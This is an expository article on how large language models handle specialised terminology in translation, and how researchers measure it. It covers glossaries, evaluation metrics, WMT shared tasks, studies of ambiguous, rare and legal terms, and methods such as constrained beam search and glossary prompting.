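# Domain-specific translation as a test of large language models: terminology control and fine-grained quality metrics

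## Terms, glossaries and translation scores

Domain-specific translation is the translation of texts from a specialised field, such as medicine, law, finance or engineering, whose readers expect particular terms. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives an example from software development. Developers who want to merge their changes into a shared code base open a *pull request*, and Spanish-speaking developers also use the English phrase because they read it every day in their interfaces and documentation. A general-purpose translation system may instead write *solicitud de extracción*, roughly "extraction request". The phrase is fine as Spanish, and a developer could work out what it means, but it is not the term developers use.

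These errors matter more as other kinds become rarer. Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* that machine translation of general text is close to human quality for several languages. They leave open whether the same systems can handle specialised vocabulary, which must be translated accurately and consistently as well as fluently.

### Terms, concepts and glossaries

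*Terminology work and terminology science* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the terms used in the study of specialised vocabulary. ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. The standard defines a *domain* as a field of special knowledge whose borders depend on the purpose at hand. Translation research uses the word just as loosely, and "domain" can mean the whole of biomedicine or one company's software manuals. A *concept* is a "unit of knowledge created by a unique combination of characteristics". For example, support for the back is the characteristic that separates the concept of a chair from that of a stool.

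A *term* is a word or phrase that names one concept in a specialised field. An older edition of the standard, which the European Parliament's terminology unit TermCoord quotes, defines it as a "verbal designation of a general concept in a specific subject field". The subject field matters to a translator because *cell* names one concept in biology, another in telephony and a third in a spreadsheet, and other languages may have a different word for each.

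One concept can also have several names. A research article may call the same thing *machine translation*, *MT*, *automatic translation* or, once the context is clear, just *translation*. Lawyers write both *employment contract* and *contract of employment*. Terminologists rank the names, placing a preferred term above admitted terms.

A *glossary* is a list that pairs source terms with the target terms a translation should use. Some companies and translators call it a termbase or a terminology dictionary. Semenov and colleagues drew the following entry from the online help pages of the software company SAP:

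> consumption model → Verbrauchsmodell

The English sentence begins "Open the consumption model containing the measures and attributes you want to include", and SAP's German version begins "Öffnen Sie das Verbrauchsmodell". Each word is ordinary, but a translator fluent in German and unfamiliar with SAP's products might prefer *Nutzungsmodell*, "usage model", and nothing in the sentence would reveal the mistake. SAP has people correct machine translations to produce its German pages. Semenov and colleagues kept entries where those people had corrected the terminology, so their list leans towards terms that a machine gets wrong.

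Here, *Verbrauchsmodell* is the *prescribed term*, the one the glossary requires. A model's *default translation* is what it writes for a term when it has no glossary. The two are often the same, in which case a correct output is no evidence that the glossary had any effect. Liao and Melero checked a large pool of possible training examples against an earlier release of their own translation model. In 47.5% of the examples, the model produced every required term without a glossary.

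Glossaries also differ in how binding they are. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates glossaries that prescribe a single form, for reasons of trademark, safety or usability, from glossaries that offer guidance on vocabulary. Any departure from a prescribed form is an error. For example, a repair manual that uses two names for one part may send a mechanic looking for two parts. When the glossary is guidance, a translation can depart from it and still be correct, which is called a *valid variation*. An example is writing *machine translation* once and *MT* from then on, as authors normally do. A plain list of word pairs doesn't show which kind of glossary it is, and a test that treats guidance as prescription will count good translations as bad ones.

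### How a language model translates

Before large language models, most neural machine translation used dedicated encoder-decoder models. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The decoder then writes the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using those vectors at every step. Developers train the model on sentences paired with their translations, and it can only translate. It isn't designed to take instructions, so if a client wants *pull request* to stay in English, a developer has to change either the training data or the search procedure that selects the output words.

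A large language model is usually a single network that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, only a small part of which is translations, and then train it further on instructions and suitable responses. To get a translation, a user writes a prompt with an instruction, the source text and, if there is one, the glossary. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything before it. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the translation is complete. In the typical set-up used in *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from Cohere, each model receives the source text, a glossary, and an instruction to apply the terminology and return only the translation.

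A model processes a glossary in its prompt like any other text, so the glossary makes the prescribed terms more probable but does not guarantee them. Where the model's default translation differs from the prescribed term, the patterns learned in training favour the default. The glossary also takes up space in the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. In Liao and Melero's system, the window is 8,192 tokens and must hold the document, the glossary and the growing translation, so they split long documents into chunks of about 500 words.

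Translating whole documents raises terminology problems that translating single sentences does not. In the sentence-level part of the WMT25 test, each sentence or short passage came with its own small dictionary, usually of one or two entries, all of which occurred in the text. The document-level part used chapters from the annual reports of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, each up to 2,000 English words long, with a dictionary of up to 1,000 entries that covered the whole report. A system therefore has to find the entries that apply to a chapter before it can use them, and it has to translate terms consistently throughout. For translation from Chinese into English, an entry could also list several targets, such as an institution's full name and its acronym. The acronym normally makes sense only after the full name has appeared, so a system that translates one sentence at a time lacks the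 context to choose between them.

### How a translation gets a score

Researchers compare translation systems using scores from five kinds of procedure. Some of these procedures need a *reference*, a translation of the same text, usually by a human, that serves as the standard for comparison.

| Family | What goes in | How the number comes out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface metric | Output and reference | A program counts the words or strings of characters that the two share | BLEU, chrF |
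| Fine-tuned metric | Source, output and usually a reference | A neural model trained on human quality ratings predicts the rating a person would give | COMET, MetricX |
| Quality estimation | Source and output only | A model predicts the quality with no reference to compare against | CometKiwi |
| LLM judge | Source and output, sometimes a reference or glossary | A language model follows a prompt to grade the translation, or to list errors that a formula converts into a score | GEMBA, AutoMQM |
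| Human annotation | Source and output | People rate the translation or mark its errors, and researchers average the results | MQM, Error Span Annotation |

The families overlap, since quality estimation often uses a fine-tuned metric without the reference. As Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, COMET uses a language model to represent the source, the output and the reference as three vectors of fixed length, and a small network turns these into a single score. Training adjusts the network to bring its scores as close as possible to those of human annotators. Such metrics lose accuracy in fields absent from their training data, as the paper's title indicates.

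In the *pull request* example, suppose the reference keeps the English phrase and the output has *solicitud de extracción*. A surface metric counts a few missing matches, as it would for a harmless synonym. A fine-tuned metric may miss the error because it is built to compare meanings, and these are close. Quality estimation has no reference or glossary to show the right term. An LLM judge could catch the error if its prompt included the glossary, as the prompts did in Semenov and colleagues' document-level test.

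But LLM judges have their own faults. *TermJudge* (2026), which introduces a metric of this kind for terminology, lists several documented in earlier research: the verdict can depend on the order of the candidates, longer answers tend to win, and rephrasing the question can change the result. Judges also tend to favour output from their own model family, so the metric uses a judge from a different family than any system it evaluates.

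Researchers check other evaluation methods against human annotation. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each error with a type, such as terminology or fluency, and a severity. Doing this properly requires specialists and is expensive. Zouhar and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgements on biomedical translations from linguists with experience in the medical domain, at roughly $27.50 to $37.50 an hour. Scores varied so much between these annotators that the researchers had to put each person's scores on a common scale before they could train a metric on them.

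To find out whether a cheap metric can stand in for expensive people, researchers measure how well its scores *correlate* with human judgements, a procedure known as *meta-evaluation*. They take translations that people have already scored, run the metric on them and ask whether the two put the translations in the same order. A common measure is Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, which leaves ties aside, it is

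τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the metric and the humans prefer the same translation, and D the number in which they prefer different ones. A value of 1 means the same order throughout, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. In practice the values are modest. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET in many variants, the best reached 0.337 on general test data, which amounts to siding with the annotators on about two pairs in three.

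That figure is for single segments, which are sentences or short passages. Researchers also compute correlations for whole systems, where averaging over many segments removes much of the noise, so a metric can rank systems well and still score individual sentences unreliably. A good correlation with overall quality also doesn't show that a metric detects wrong terms, because these are only a small share of all errors. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) consider it unclear whether metrics designed for sentences capture the quality of a document when researchers apply them to several sentences at once.

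### WMT and its shared tasks

Much of the evidence on terminology comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. It began as a workshop in 2006 and held its eleventh edition as a conference in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. WMT is best known for its *shared tasks*, open competitions in which teams translate the same source texts by a deadline and the organisers score all the translations in the same way. According to WMT (2026), the test texts for that year's terminology task appeared on 30 June, submissions closed on 31 July and the analysis was complete by 11 September.

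This was the fourth terminology task, after those of 2021, 2023 and 2025. It added Polish and Basque, two highly inflected languages, so a system that copies glossary entries exactly can produce ungrammatical text. For example, the dictionary gives *wał rozrządu* for *camshaft*, but the sample translation uses *wału rozrządu* because the grammar requires a different case.

Teams translate the same texts under up to three conditions: with no glossary, with the proper glossary, and with a "random" glossary of ordinary words from the text. For the SAP sentence about the consumption model, the random glossary listed *aufnehmen* as the translation of *include* and *möchten* as the translation of *want*. The random glossary serves as a control, because any glossary taken from the reference translation gives away part of the answer, and this alone may raise scores. If the proper glossary helps more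 than the random one, the extra gain is due to the terms.

WMT's larger competition, the general translation task, bases its final ranking on human evaluation, which professional annotators carried out in 2025 (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers had first issued an automatic ranking, in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), and warned that it might favour certain entries. Some systems generate several candidate translations and keep the one that a quality metric scores highest, so a ranking by similar metrics overrates them. The 2025 terminology task had no such human ranking. Its results rest on surface metrics, LLM judges and counts of correct terms, and are more reliable evidence of whether a prescribed term appeared than of whether the translation was good.

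Interest in the subject has grown quickly, at least by the number of papers. Semenov and colleagues found only two papers on terminology translation at the 2024 conference, a year without a terminology task. The 2026 programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, has thirteen papers from teams in that year's terminology task alone.

### What a specialised text demands

The translator of a specialised text must first know the terms. Without a glossary, they will get a Spanish guide for developers right only if they have seen *pull request* in Spanish documentation before. They must also use the prescribed term where there is one, even when they would usually choose a different word or the grammar needs an ending that the glossary does not list. Finally, they must keep terms consistent throughout, so that a reader who learned the name of a part in chapter one recognises it in chapter nine.

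A system can meet any one of these demands and fail the others. A model with no knowledge of SAP's software can still copy *Verbrauchsmodell* from its prompt, which is why researchers also test systems without a glossary. A model with good knowledge of a field may still default to a translation that a particular client doesn't want. For the 2026 task, WMT defines consistency by how far a system departs from its own most consistent translation of a term, so a system that always wrote *solicitud de extracción* would be perfectly consistent.

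## Choosing the right term without a glossary

Italian legal texts often shorten the names of official acts. A *decreto legislativo* (legislative decree), a *decreto ingiuntivo* (payment order) and a *decreto di condanna* (penalty order) can each appear as plain *decreto*. German shortens such names less often. A translator working into the German of South Tyrol, a province of northern Italy where Italian and German are both official, must therefore choose between *gesetzesvertretendes Dekret*, *Mahndekret* and *Strafbefehl*. The example comes from *The LegISTyr Test Set* (Di Natale, Stemle and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a collection of Italian legal sentences for testing translation systems.

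To translate *decreto* correctly without a glossary, a language model, like a human translator, must recognise it as a legal term, work out from the context which act it names, and recall the word that South Tyrolean authorities use for that act. A German sentence can read fluently and still use the wrong term for the decree. Even with a glossary, if the entry gives three German equivalents for *decreto*, the translator or model still has to choose between them.

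### Recognising and correcting scientific terms

Most tests score only the finished translation, so they can't show which of these abilities failed. A competition at SIGTURK 2026, a workshop on language technology for Turkic languages, scored some of them separately. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes its dataset of 3,300 English–Turkish sentence pairs, with 1,100 each from mathematics, physics and computer science. Of these, 1,185 come from Wikipedia articles and 2,115 from thesis abstracts at six Turkish universities. For every sentence, three annotators marked the terms in both languages, paired them, and corrected Turkish terms that disagreed with terimler.org, an online dictionary of scientific terms. This produced 10,157 term pairs.

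Gebeşce and colleagues call these pairs expert-validated. The 43 annotators were mostly between 18 and 25, had a degree or were close to finishing one, and had passed a quiz of 30 sentence pairs. They didn't always agree on which words were terms, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.71 for English and 0.67 for Turkish, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The competition had three subtasks:

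- **Term detection.** The system receives a sentence, its translation and the surrounding paragraph, and must find the terms in both languages and pair them. The score is F1, which combines the share of marked words that really belong to terms (precision) with the share of term words that the system found (recall).
- **Term correction.** The system receives terms with wrong translations, along with hints from experts, and must write the right form. In one example, the draft has *tcp 3 yollu el sıkışmasını* for "TCP three-way handshake" and the hint is *üç yönlü tokalaşma*. The answer, *tcp 3 yönlü tokalaşmasını*, uses the hint's wording and adds the ending that the sentence needs. Only an exact match counts.
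- **End-to-end post-editing.** The system receives a draft translation and the dictionary, and must find and fix the wrong terms itself. The scores are chrF and BLEU, with the corrected sentence as the reference.

| System | Detection (F1) | Correction (exact match) | Post-editing (chrF) | Post-editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 83.97 | 64.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 80.43 | 57.93 |
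| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.30 | 74.59 | 52.82 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 78.83 | 55.18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46 | 0.24 | 81.70 | 62.59 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | – | – | 85.79 | 70.27 |
| Human annotators | 0.83 | 0.60 | – | – |

GPT-5.2 was better than the annotators at detecting terms, but it corrected only 40% of them exactly, even with hints in its prompt. Some failures may come from Turkish endings, since one wrong suffix prevents an exact match. But when Gebeşce and colleagues analysed the errors, they found that models mostly produced a familiar term instead of using the hint. The correction test contains only terms whose existing translation was wrong, so it penalises a system for keeping the usual word, which would often be right in ordinary text.

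The best post-editing score came from a model with only four billion parameters, which the team New Mind AI Research trained with translation examples and then reinforcement learning. It beat GPT-5.2 by more than five BLEU points. Gebeşce and colleagues conclude that small specialised models can outperform much larger general ones when terminology matters, but the scores are weak evidence for this. Another team, Co-Text, got 69.42 BLEU from Llama 4 Scout with no extra training by giving it the sentences of a paragraph together, compared with 62.53 when it translated one sentence at a time. Most of each draft should stay as it is, so a system can also gain BLEU points by leaving good text unchanged. The results include no score for the unedited drafts, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead came from better terms.

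In another comparison, a system that forced dictionary terms into the text scored 36.38 BLEU, while one that reasoned about whether to use them scored 58.27. Gebeşce and colleagues attribute the gap to the forced terms and state that both systems ran on Llama 4 Scout, but they also describe the first system as using Mistral Large for post-editing. Mistral Large scored about 13 points lower than Llama 4 Scout in Co-Text's sentence-by-sentence runs, so the choice of model may explain much of the difference.

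### Terms with several translations

A model can recognise a term and give it an accepted translation that is wrong in context. Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues studied this problem at SAP in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025). SAP's dictionary lists 27 German translations of *transfer*. A transfer of data is an *Übertragung*, a transfer of goods may be an *Übergabe*, and a transferred phone call is a *Weiterleitung*. *Transfer* is the extreme case, but the dictionary's ambiguous terms have 3.3 translations on average.

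Berger and colleagues searched years of SAP's *post-edits*, which are machine translations that its translators have corrected. They looked for sentences where the editor had replaced one dictionary translation of a term with another, and found 123,518 training examples. Each contains an English source, a rejected German translation and a preferred one. The rejected term is a valid translation in general but was wrong in that sentence.

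Before fine-tuning, Tower, an open translation model with seven billion parameters, chose the editor's term 36.1% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited sentences, which makes each word of the preferred translation more probable, raised this to 53.7%. The model now used one of the term's dictionary translations 94.4% of the time, so it had learned the vocabulary. But in 34.4% of cases it repeated the term the editor had rejected. Fine-tuning on good translations alone doesn't show a model which alternatives to avoid.

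*Preference optimisation* uses both translations. For a source sentence x, let s(y) be the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a translation y. With y₊ as the edited translation and y₋ as the rejected one, training minimises

L = ℓ( s(y₊) − s(y₋), 1/(2β) )

where ℓ measures the distance between the two values. Training therefore pushes the preferred translation ahead of the rejected one by a fixed margin. Berger and colleagues set β to 0.25, which makes the margin 2. At that margin, the preferred translation's tokens are on average about seven times as probable as the rejected one's, since e² ≈ 7.4.

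The two translations may share most of their words, and the difference that matters is the term, so Berger and colleagues added a version of the loss computed only on the term's tokens. Their best model combined both versions of the loss with further ordinary fine-tuning on whole sentences and on terms alone. It chose the editor's term 56.3% of the time, with no significant change in COMET. This improvement of 2.6 percentage points is statistically significant but small next to the 17.6 points from the first round of fine-tuning. A model trained on terms alone chose the editor's term nearly as often, but its COMET score was significantly lower.

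The same test shows how little a dictionary can help with ambiguity. Berger and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 without a dictionary, then again with every dictionary translation of the relevant terms in the prompt and an instruction to choose the best one.

| GPT-4.1 | Any dictionary translation | The editor's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the dictionary | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| With the dictionary | 98.2% | 37.1% |

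With the dictionary, GPT-4.1 almost always used a listed translation, but it chose the right one less often. A random choice from the list would be right 24.9% of the time. One sample prompt offers *Bezugsmenge*, *Referenzmenge* and *Preiseinheit* for "reference quantity", but the sentence to translate gives little indication of which to choose: "You can display the reference quantity and the simulation quantity side by side."

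These figures understate how well GPT-4.1 would do on ordinary SAP text, because an earlier system got every ambiguous term in the test wrong. Editors also differ in the terms they choose, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, so another editor might have accepted some of the answers counted as errors. The researchers did not measure how often two editors agree, which would show how high a score is possible.

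### Rare terms

Unlike *transfer*, a common word with too many translations, some terms have one good translation that a model has rarely or never seen. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, looked for this problem in two books by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. *On Mixtures* explains a theory of bodily qualities in ordinary expository prose and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a huge collection of recipes, mostly for plasters, that nobody had translated into English.

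The researchers took ten passages of roughly 215 words from each book. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated every passage, for a total of 60 translations. The prompt asked for technical terminology and scholarly precision but included no glossary. Specialists in ancient medicine then marked the errors without knowing which model had produced which translation. At least two of them checked every passage against the Greek, and they discussed their differences until they agreed.

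Each translation started with 100 points and lost points for errors:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / number of words

Here, *minor*, *major* and *critical* are the numbers of errors at each level of severity. One critical error in a passage of 215 words lowers the score by almost 12 points. A score of 95 meant that a reader could rely on the translation for the main claims and concepts, and any translation that scored below 87 failed.

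*On Mixtures* averaged 95.2 and the drug book 79.9. Most of the gap came from two passages packed with ingredients. On one, GPT-5 scored 0, Claude 21.8 and Gemini 65.8. On the other, the scores ranged from 25.2 to 54.2. The other eight drug passages averaged 91.4. COMET scores barely reflected the failures. GPT-5's translation with a score of 0 still got a COMET score of 73.3, against an average of 77.3 for those eight passages.

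To test whether rare words explained the pattern, Zainaldin and colleagues used a ten-million-word collection of ancient Greek, most of it literary. They counted a word as rare if its dictionary form appeared fewer than 50 times there. The share of rare words in a passage is its *rare-term ratio*. The two disastrous passages had ratios of .41 and .43, and no other passage was above .24. Across the ten drug passages, the correlation between this ratio and the average score was −.97.

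Zainaldin and colleagues warn that passages with ratios above .30 led to catastrophic failures in all three models. That is true of their data, but no passage had a ratio between .24 and .41, so the failures could begin anywhere in that range. The two extreme passages also account for much of the correlation, which weakens to −.71 without them and narrowly misses statistical significance. The study is good evidence that models fail when a text is full of rare terms, but much weaker evidence about the effect of smaller differences in rarity.

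The errors support this explanation. Terminology accounted for 75% of all errors in the drug book, compared with 44% in *On Mixtures*. Of the 57 critical errors, 20 involved mineral compounds and 15 involved plants. Some of these words are hard for human experts too. For example, nobody is sure which copper compound Galen meant by *chalkitis*. But the models also failed on words that specialists find easy, such as *elelisphakos* (sage).

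Alternatively, the models may have seen the published translations of *On Mixtures* during training and partly remembered them. Their wording gives this some support, since it overlapped much more with the reference translations for *On Mixtures* than for the drug book, even where they translated the drug book well. But memory can't explain why quality varied so much within the drug book, because the models had no English translation of it to remember.

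Rarity isn't the only reason models miss specialised terms. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) reports a check of 40 translations of legal passages by small translation models for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language. The models generally preserved the grammar and the citations but missed conventional legal terms such as "civil registry" and "death certificate". Of the 60 different glossary forms they missed, only eight had appeared twice or less in training. The median was ten appearances, which is still not many.

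### Terms tied to one legal system

The right legal term depends on whose law the text is about, so neither frequency nor context can settle the choice. A collective bargaining agreement is a *Tarifvertrag* in Germany, a *Kollektivvertrag* in Austria and South Tyrol, and a *Gesamtarbeitsvertrag* in Switzerland, and the rules for these agreements also differ. About 300,000 people in South Tyrol speak German as their first language, but they live under Italian law, and a local commission sets official German terms that public authorities must use. Most German legal text comes from elsewhere, so a model's default translation is likely to be a term from another country's law.

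The LegISTyr test set contains more than 2,000 Italian sentences, each paired with a legal term and its South Tyrolean equivalent. Where possible, it also lists the terms used in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Eurac Research, the institute in South Tyrol that published it, suggests using these variants to measure how much the larger varieties of legal German influence a translation. Evaluators can use the list to identify which country a wrong term came from, which they could not do with an ordinary reference translation alone.

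One part of the set has 250 sentences with *homonyms*, terms whose meaning changes between areas of law. *Procedura concorsuale* means insolvency proceedings in one area and a competitive examination for a job in another. Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Alber (2026), in *Let’s Tackle This Translation Task*, gave models these sentences with both the right and the wrong German terms in the prompt. This tests whether a model can identify the concept, since it doesn't have to recall the German word. They also varied how much reasoning the models could write before answering.

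| Model | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / GPT-5.1 | 64.8% (GPT-4.1) | 85.6% (GPT-5.1) | 86.8% (GPT-5.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.8% | 78.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 73.6% | 61.2% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 / R1 | 71.6% (V3.1) | – | 76.8% (R1) |

Longer reasoning gave the best result in every row, although the improvement for DeepSeek was not statistically significant. The Gemini and Qwen rows give the clearest evidence because the other two compare different models. Qwen did worse with a little reasoning than with none, so adding reasoning does not always help.

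Di Natale and colleagues also read the reasoning that Qwen and DeepSeek wrote. It usually identified the right area of law but rarely mentioned that South Tyrol might have its own terms, and one passage concluded that "standard German terms should suffice". In another case, DeepSeek's stated reason for choosing *Bestandnehmer*, a South Tyrolean word for a leaseholder, was that it looked less common and so was probably local. But it left the other party to the contract as *Vermieter* (landlord) instead of using the matching term, *Bestandgeber*. The researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the mismatched pair appears in the translation itself.

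Models do less well when they have to supply the South Tyrolean term themselves. Di Natale, Chiocchetti and colleagues found in *Beyond Simple Term Injection* (2026) that even the best reasoning models struggled to find the correct terms without an outside terminology resource. Small dedicated translation systems trained on local legal texts remained competitive with them. Reasoning clearly helped with homonyms but did little when the model simply had to insert a given term. These results fit together, because longer reasoning can help a model work out which concept a sentence is about but can't supply a word the model never learned. According to Machine Translate, the same group also brought a test suite on legal terminology in several varieties of German to WMT 2026.

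### How much strong models already know

Strong models arguably already know most of the terms they need. Without a dictionary, GPT-4.1 found an accepted SAP translation 87% of the time on terms that earlier systems had trouble with. GPT-5.2 detected scientific terms better than trained annotators did. Models translated Galen's expository prose well, and most of his previously untranslated passages on drugs almost as well. A company that used a recent model for routine documents and checked a random sample of sentences might reasonably conclude that terminology was no longer much of a problem.

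A random sample can be misleading because the errors cluster. In the Galen study, three of the ten drug passages contained 49 of the 57 critical errors. A high average doesn't help someone who needs to read one of those three. Under a stricter rule that fails any translation with a critical error, 57% of the drug translations failed, compared with 13% for *On Mixtures*.

The tests with the worst results have the opposite bias. Berger and colleagues tested ambiguous terms that a machine had already got wrong, and the SIGTURK correction task left out terms that were already right, so neither can show how often such errors occur in everyday translation. Both show that a model can produce plausible terms, or even have the right one in its prompt, and still choose badly.

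As a simple precaution, Zainaldin and colleagues suggest counting the rare words in a text and sending the passages with the most to an expert. This should work for plant names and minerals. It would not catch *transfer* or *decreto*, which are common words, or a familiar German legal term that belongs to the wrong country. To catch those, a checker needs to know the intended meaning and readers.

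Newer models will probably narrow some of these gaps. The leading models in these tests date from 2025, and the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 on legal homonyms suggests that models are quickly getting better at identifying the concept from context. Local and company-specific vocabulary may improve more slowly, because there is less text to learn it from. In 2026, organisers of WMT's terminology task still described translating terminology-heavy texts as "far from saturation", and the title of their findings suggests that the main difficulty is finding the terms rather than using them.

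Terminology databases already contain some of the missing knowledge, in more detail than a list of word pairs. South Tyrol's public database, bistro, gives definitions, examples of use and the legal system each term belongs to. According to its entry for *locatario*, *Mieter* is only for tenancy agreements, while *Bestandnehmer* covers leases in general. In the homonym study, Di Natale and colleagues argue that models need access to this kind of information, because a pair of candidate terms alone doesn't show when to use each one.

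## Methods that make a model use prescribed terms

*Terminology control* is any method that makes a translation system use prescribed terms. With *hard control*, the software guarantees that the prescribed string appears in the output. With *soft control*, the model receives the term in its input or is trained to use such terms. This makes the term more likely to appear, but the model can still write something else.

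Consider a line that might appear in a car repair manual, "Do not remove the camshaft", and the *camshaft* entry from the 2026 task's English–Polish dictionary:

> camshaft → wał rozrządu

Suppose the glossary prescribes *wał rozrządu*, but a model defaults to another Polish name, *wałek rozrządu*, and writes *Nie wyjmuj wałka rozrządu*. The translation that follows the glossary is *Nie wyjmuj wału rozrządu*. In Polish the object of a negated verb takes the genitive case, which turns *wał* into *wału*. A control method therefore has to replace the default term and produce an inflected form that the glossary doesn't list.

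### Forcing the term into the output

Many translation systems choose their words by *beam search*. At each step, the software extends several partial translations by one token and keeps those with the highest total probability. The simplest way to force a term into the output is to prevent the translation from ending until the term has appeared. Salmenkivi-Friberg, Hauhio and Nieminen (2026), in *Evaluating Terminology Translation Methods*, explain that this fails because no single step requires the term, so a model that gives it a low probability can keep generating other words forever.

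In 2017 Hokamp and Liu introduced *grid beam search*, which sorts the partial translations into banks according to how many tokens of the prescribed term they contain. If each Polish word counts as one token, the camshaft sentence needs three banks:

- Bank 0 holds partial translations with no part of the term, such as *Nie wyjmuj wałka*.
- Bank 1 holds those that have begun the term, such as *Nie wyjmuj wał*.
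- Bank 2 holds those that contain all of *wał rozrządu*.

At every step, the software extends each partial translation in the usual way and also tries adding the next token of the term. It compares partial translations only within the same bank, so the more probable *Nie wyjmuj wałka* can't eliminate *Nie wyjmuj wał*. The software accepts a finished translation only from bank 2. Since it has tried the term at every position, the term ends up where the model gives it the highest probability.

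The result is *Nie wyjmuj wał rozrządu*, which has the right term in the wrong case. In later versions that track the constraints with a finite-state machine (a set of rules for which word sequences count as complete), a developer can reduce this problem by listing every case form and accepting any of them. But the software must still insert one of the forms, even in a sentence where the term doesn't belong.

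Filling all the banks also takes a lot of computation. In 2018 Post and Vilar changed how the search divides its capacity among the banks, so that the total capacity need not grow with the number of constraints. The method works with any model without retraining, but it requires control over the search, which users of commercial language models usually don't have.

Other methods edit the text instead of the search. A program can replace *camshaft* with a placeholder, have the model translate "Do not remove the TERM1" as *Nie wyjmuj TERM1*, and then fill in the glossary form. Guttmann, Charkiewicz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Laniqo at WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* that hiding the source term deprives the model of context and can make the rest of the sentence less fluent. Bane, Zaretskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Coming to Terms with Glossary Enforcement*, also discuss alignment-based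 insertion, in which a program finds the words in a finished translation that correspond to the source term and replaces them. In their basic form, both techniques insert the glossary form *wał* where the sentence needs *wału*.

### Annotating the source text

In 2019 Dinu and colleagues annotated glossary terms in the source side of the training data with the translations that appeared in the target sentences, so that the model learned to copy those translations. Their *append* version would give the model "Do not remove the camshaft wał rozrządu", with a label on each token showing whether it belongs to the source text or to an annotation. Their *replace* version would give it "Do not remove the wał rozrządu".

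According to Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues, appending is the weaker form of control because *camshaft* remains in the input, and the model may translate it in the usual way. Replacing the word removes that option, but the control is still soft, since the rest of the sentence can lead the model to produce a different word.

Copying a glossary term into a translation works when the sentence needs the same form of the word. In *Facilitating Terminology Translation with Target Lemma Annotations*, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2021) objected that most research assumed terms already inflected for the sentence, which professional translators' glossaries rarely provide. They annotated the source text with the *lemma*, or dictionary form, of each target term and left the target sentence inflected. The model learns to adapt terms to the grammar instead of copying them, because it trains on many pairs such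 as *wał* in the source and *wału* in the translation.

One soft method, *back-translation substitution*, needs no training. Hauhio and Friberg introduced it in 2024. The software translates the prescribed term back into the source language and replaces the original term in the source sentence with the result, but only if a model rates the prescribed term as a more probable translation of the new wording than of the original. The method can't help with the camshaft if *wał rozrządu* comes back as "camshaft", because the source sentence would stay the same.

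### Hard and soft control compared by human judges

Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues compared five systems for translating English into Finnish, a language with many word endings. The first had no terminology control. The second combined constrained beam search with back-translation substitution. The third used a model trained on annotated source text, and the fourth added constrained beam search to that model. The fifth was Gemma 3, an open language model from Google with 12 billion parameters, which received the terms in its prompt.

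Three evaluators judged all five translations of each of 100 sentences. Eighty-two sentences came from two Finnish government termbanks, and 18 mentioned fictional brands that the system had to replace with other fictional brands. Gemma and the term-trained model without forced terms did better on fluency, meaning and term correctness than the two systems with constrained beam search. Gemma left more terms untranslated than the other three systems with terminology control. The number of missing terms did not clearly differ between hard and soft control.

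One reason is that termbanks are written for people. An entry may give the full title "presenting official of the Government", although "presenting official" is enough in a sentence that has already mentioned the Government. Hard control inserts the full title anyway, which makes the sentence repetitive. The program that looked up the terms also made mistakes, and only soft methods let the model ignore them.

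The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Gemma received all the synonyms in the termbank while the other systems received one at random. It is still good evidence against forcing terms into Finnish. Hard control also did poorly on the brand names, at least by automatic scores on the full dataset, even though every constraint there was correct. Two of the three researchers had developed the hard method they tested, so they had no obvious reason to be biased against it.

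### Glossaries in the prompt

The easiest method with a large language model is to put the glossary entry in the prompt and ask the model to use it. A model with good Polish can work out that the sentence needs *wału*. Whether it uses the prescribed term at all depends heavily on the model. *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (Liu, Qader and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two open models, the four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. With the proper glossary in the prompt, the models wrote the exact prescribed string for about 55% of German terms and little more than 40% of Russian ones.

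The same models reproduced 71% to 82% of the words in the random glossaries. Liu and colleagues explain that most of these words have general meanings, so the default translation is often right. The Russian result is also partly due to the counting method, since exact matching counts a correctly inflected term as a miss.

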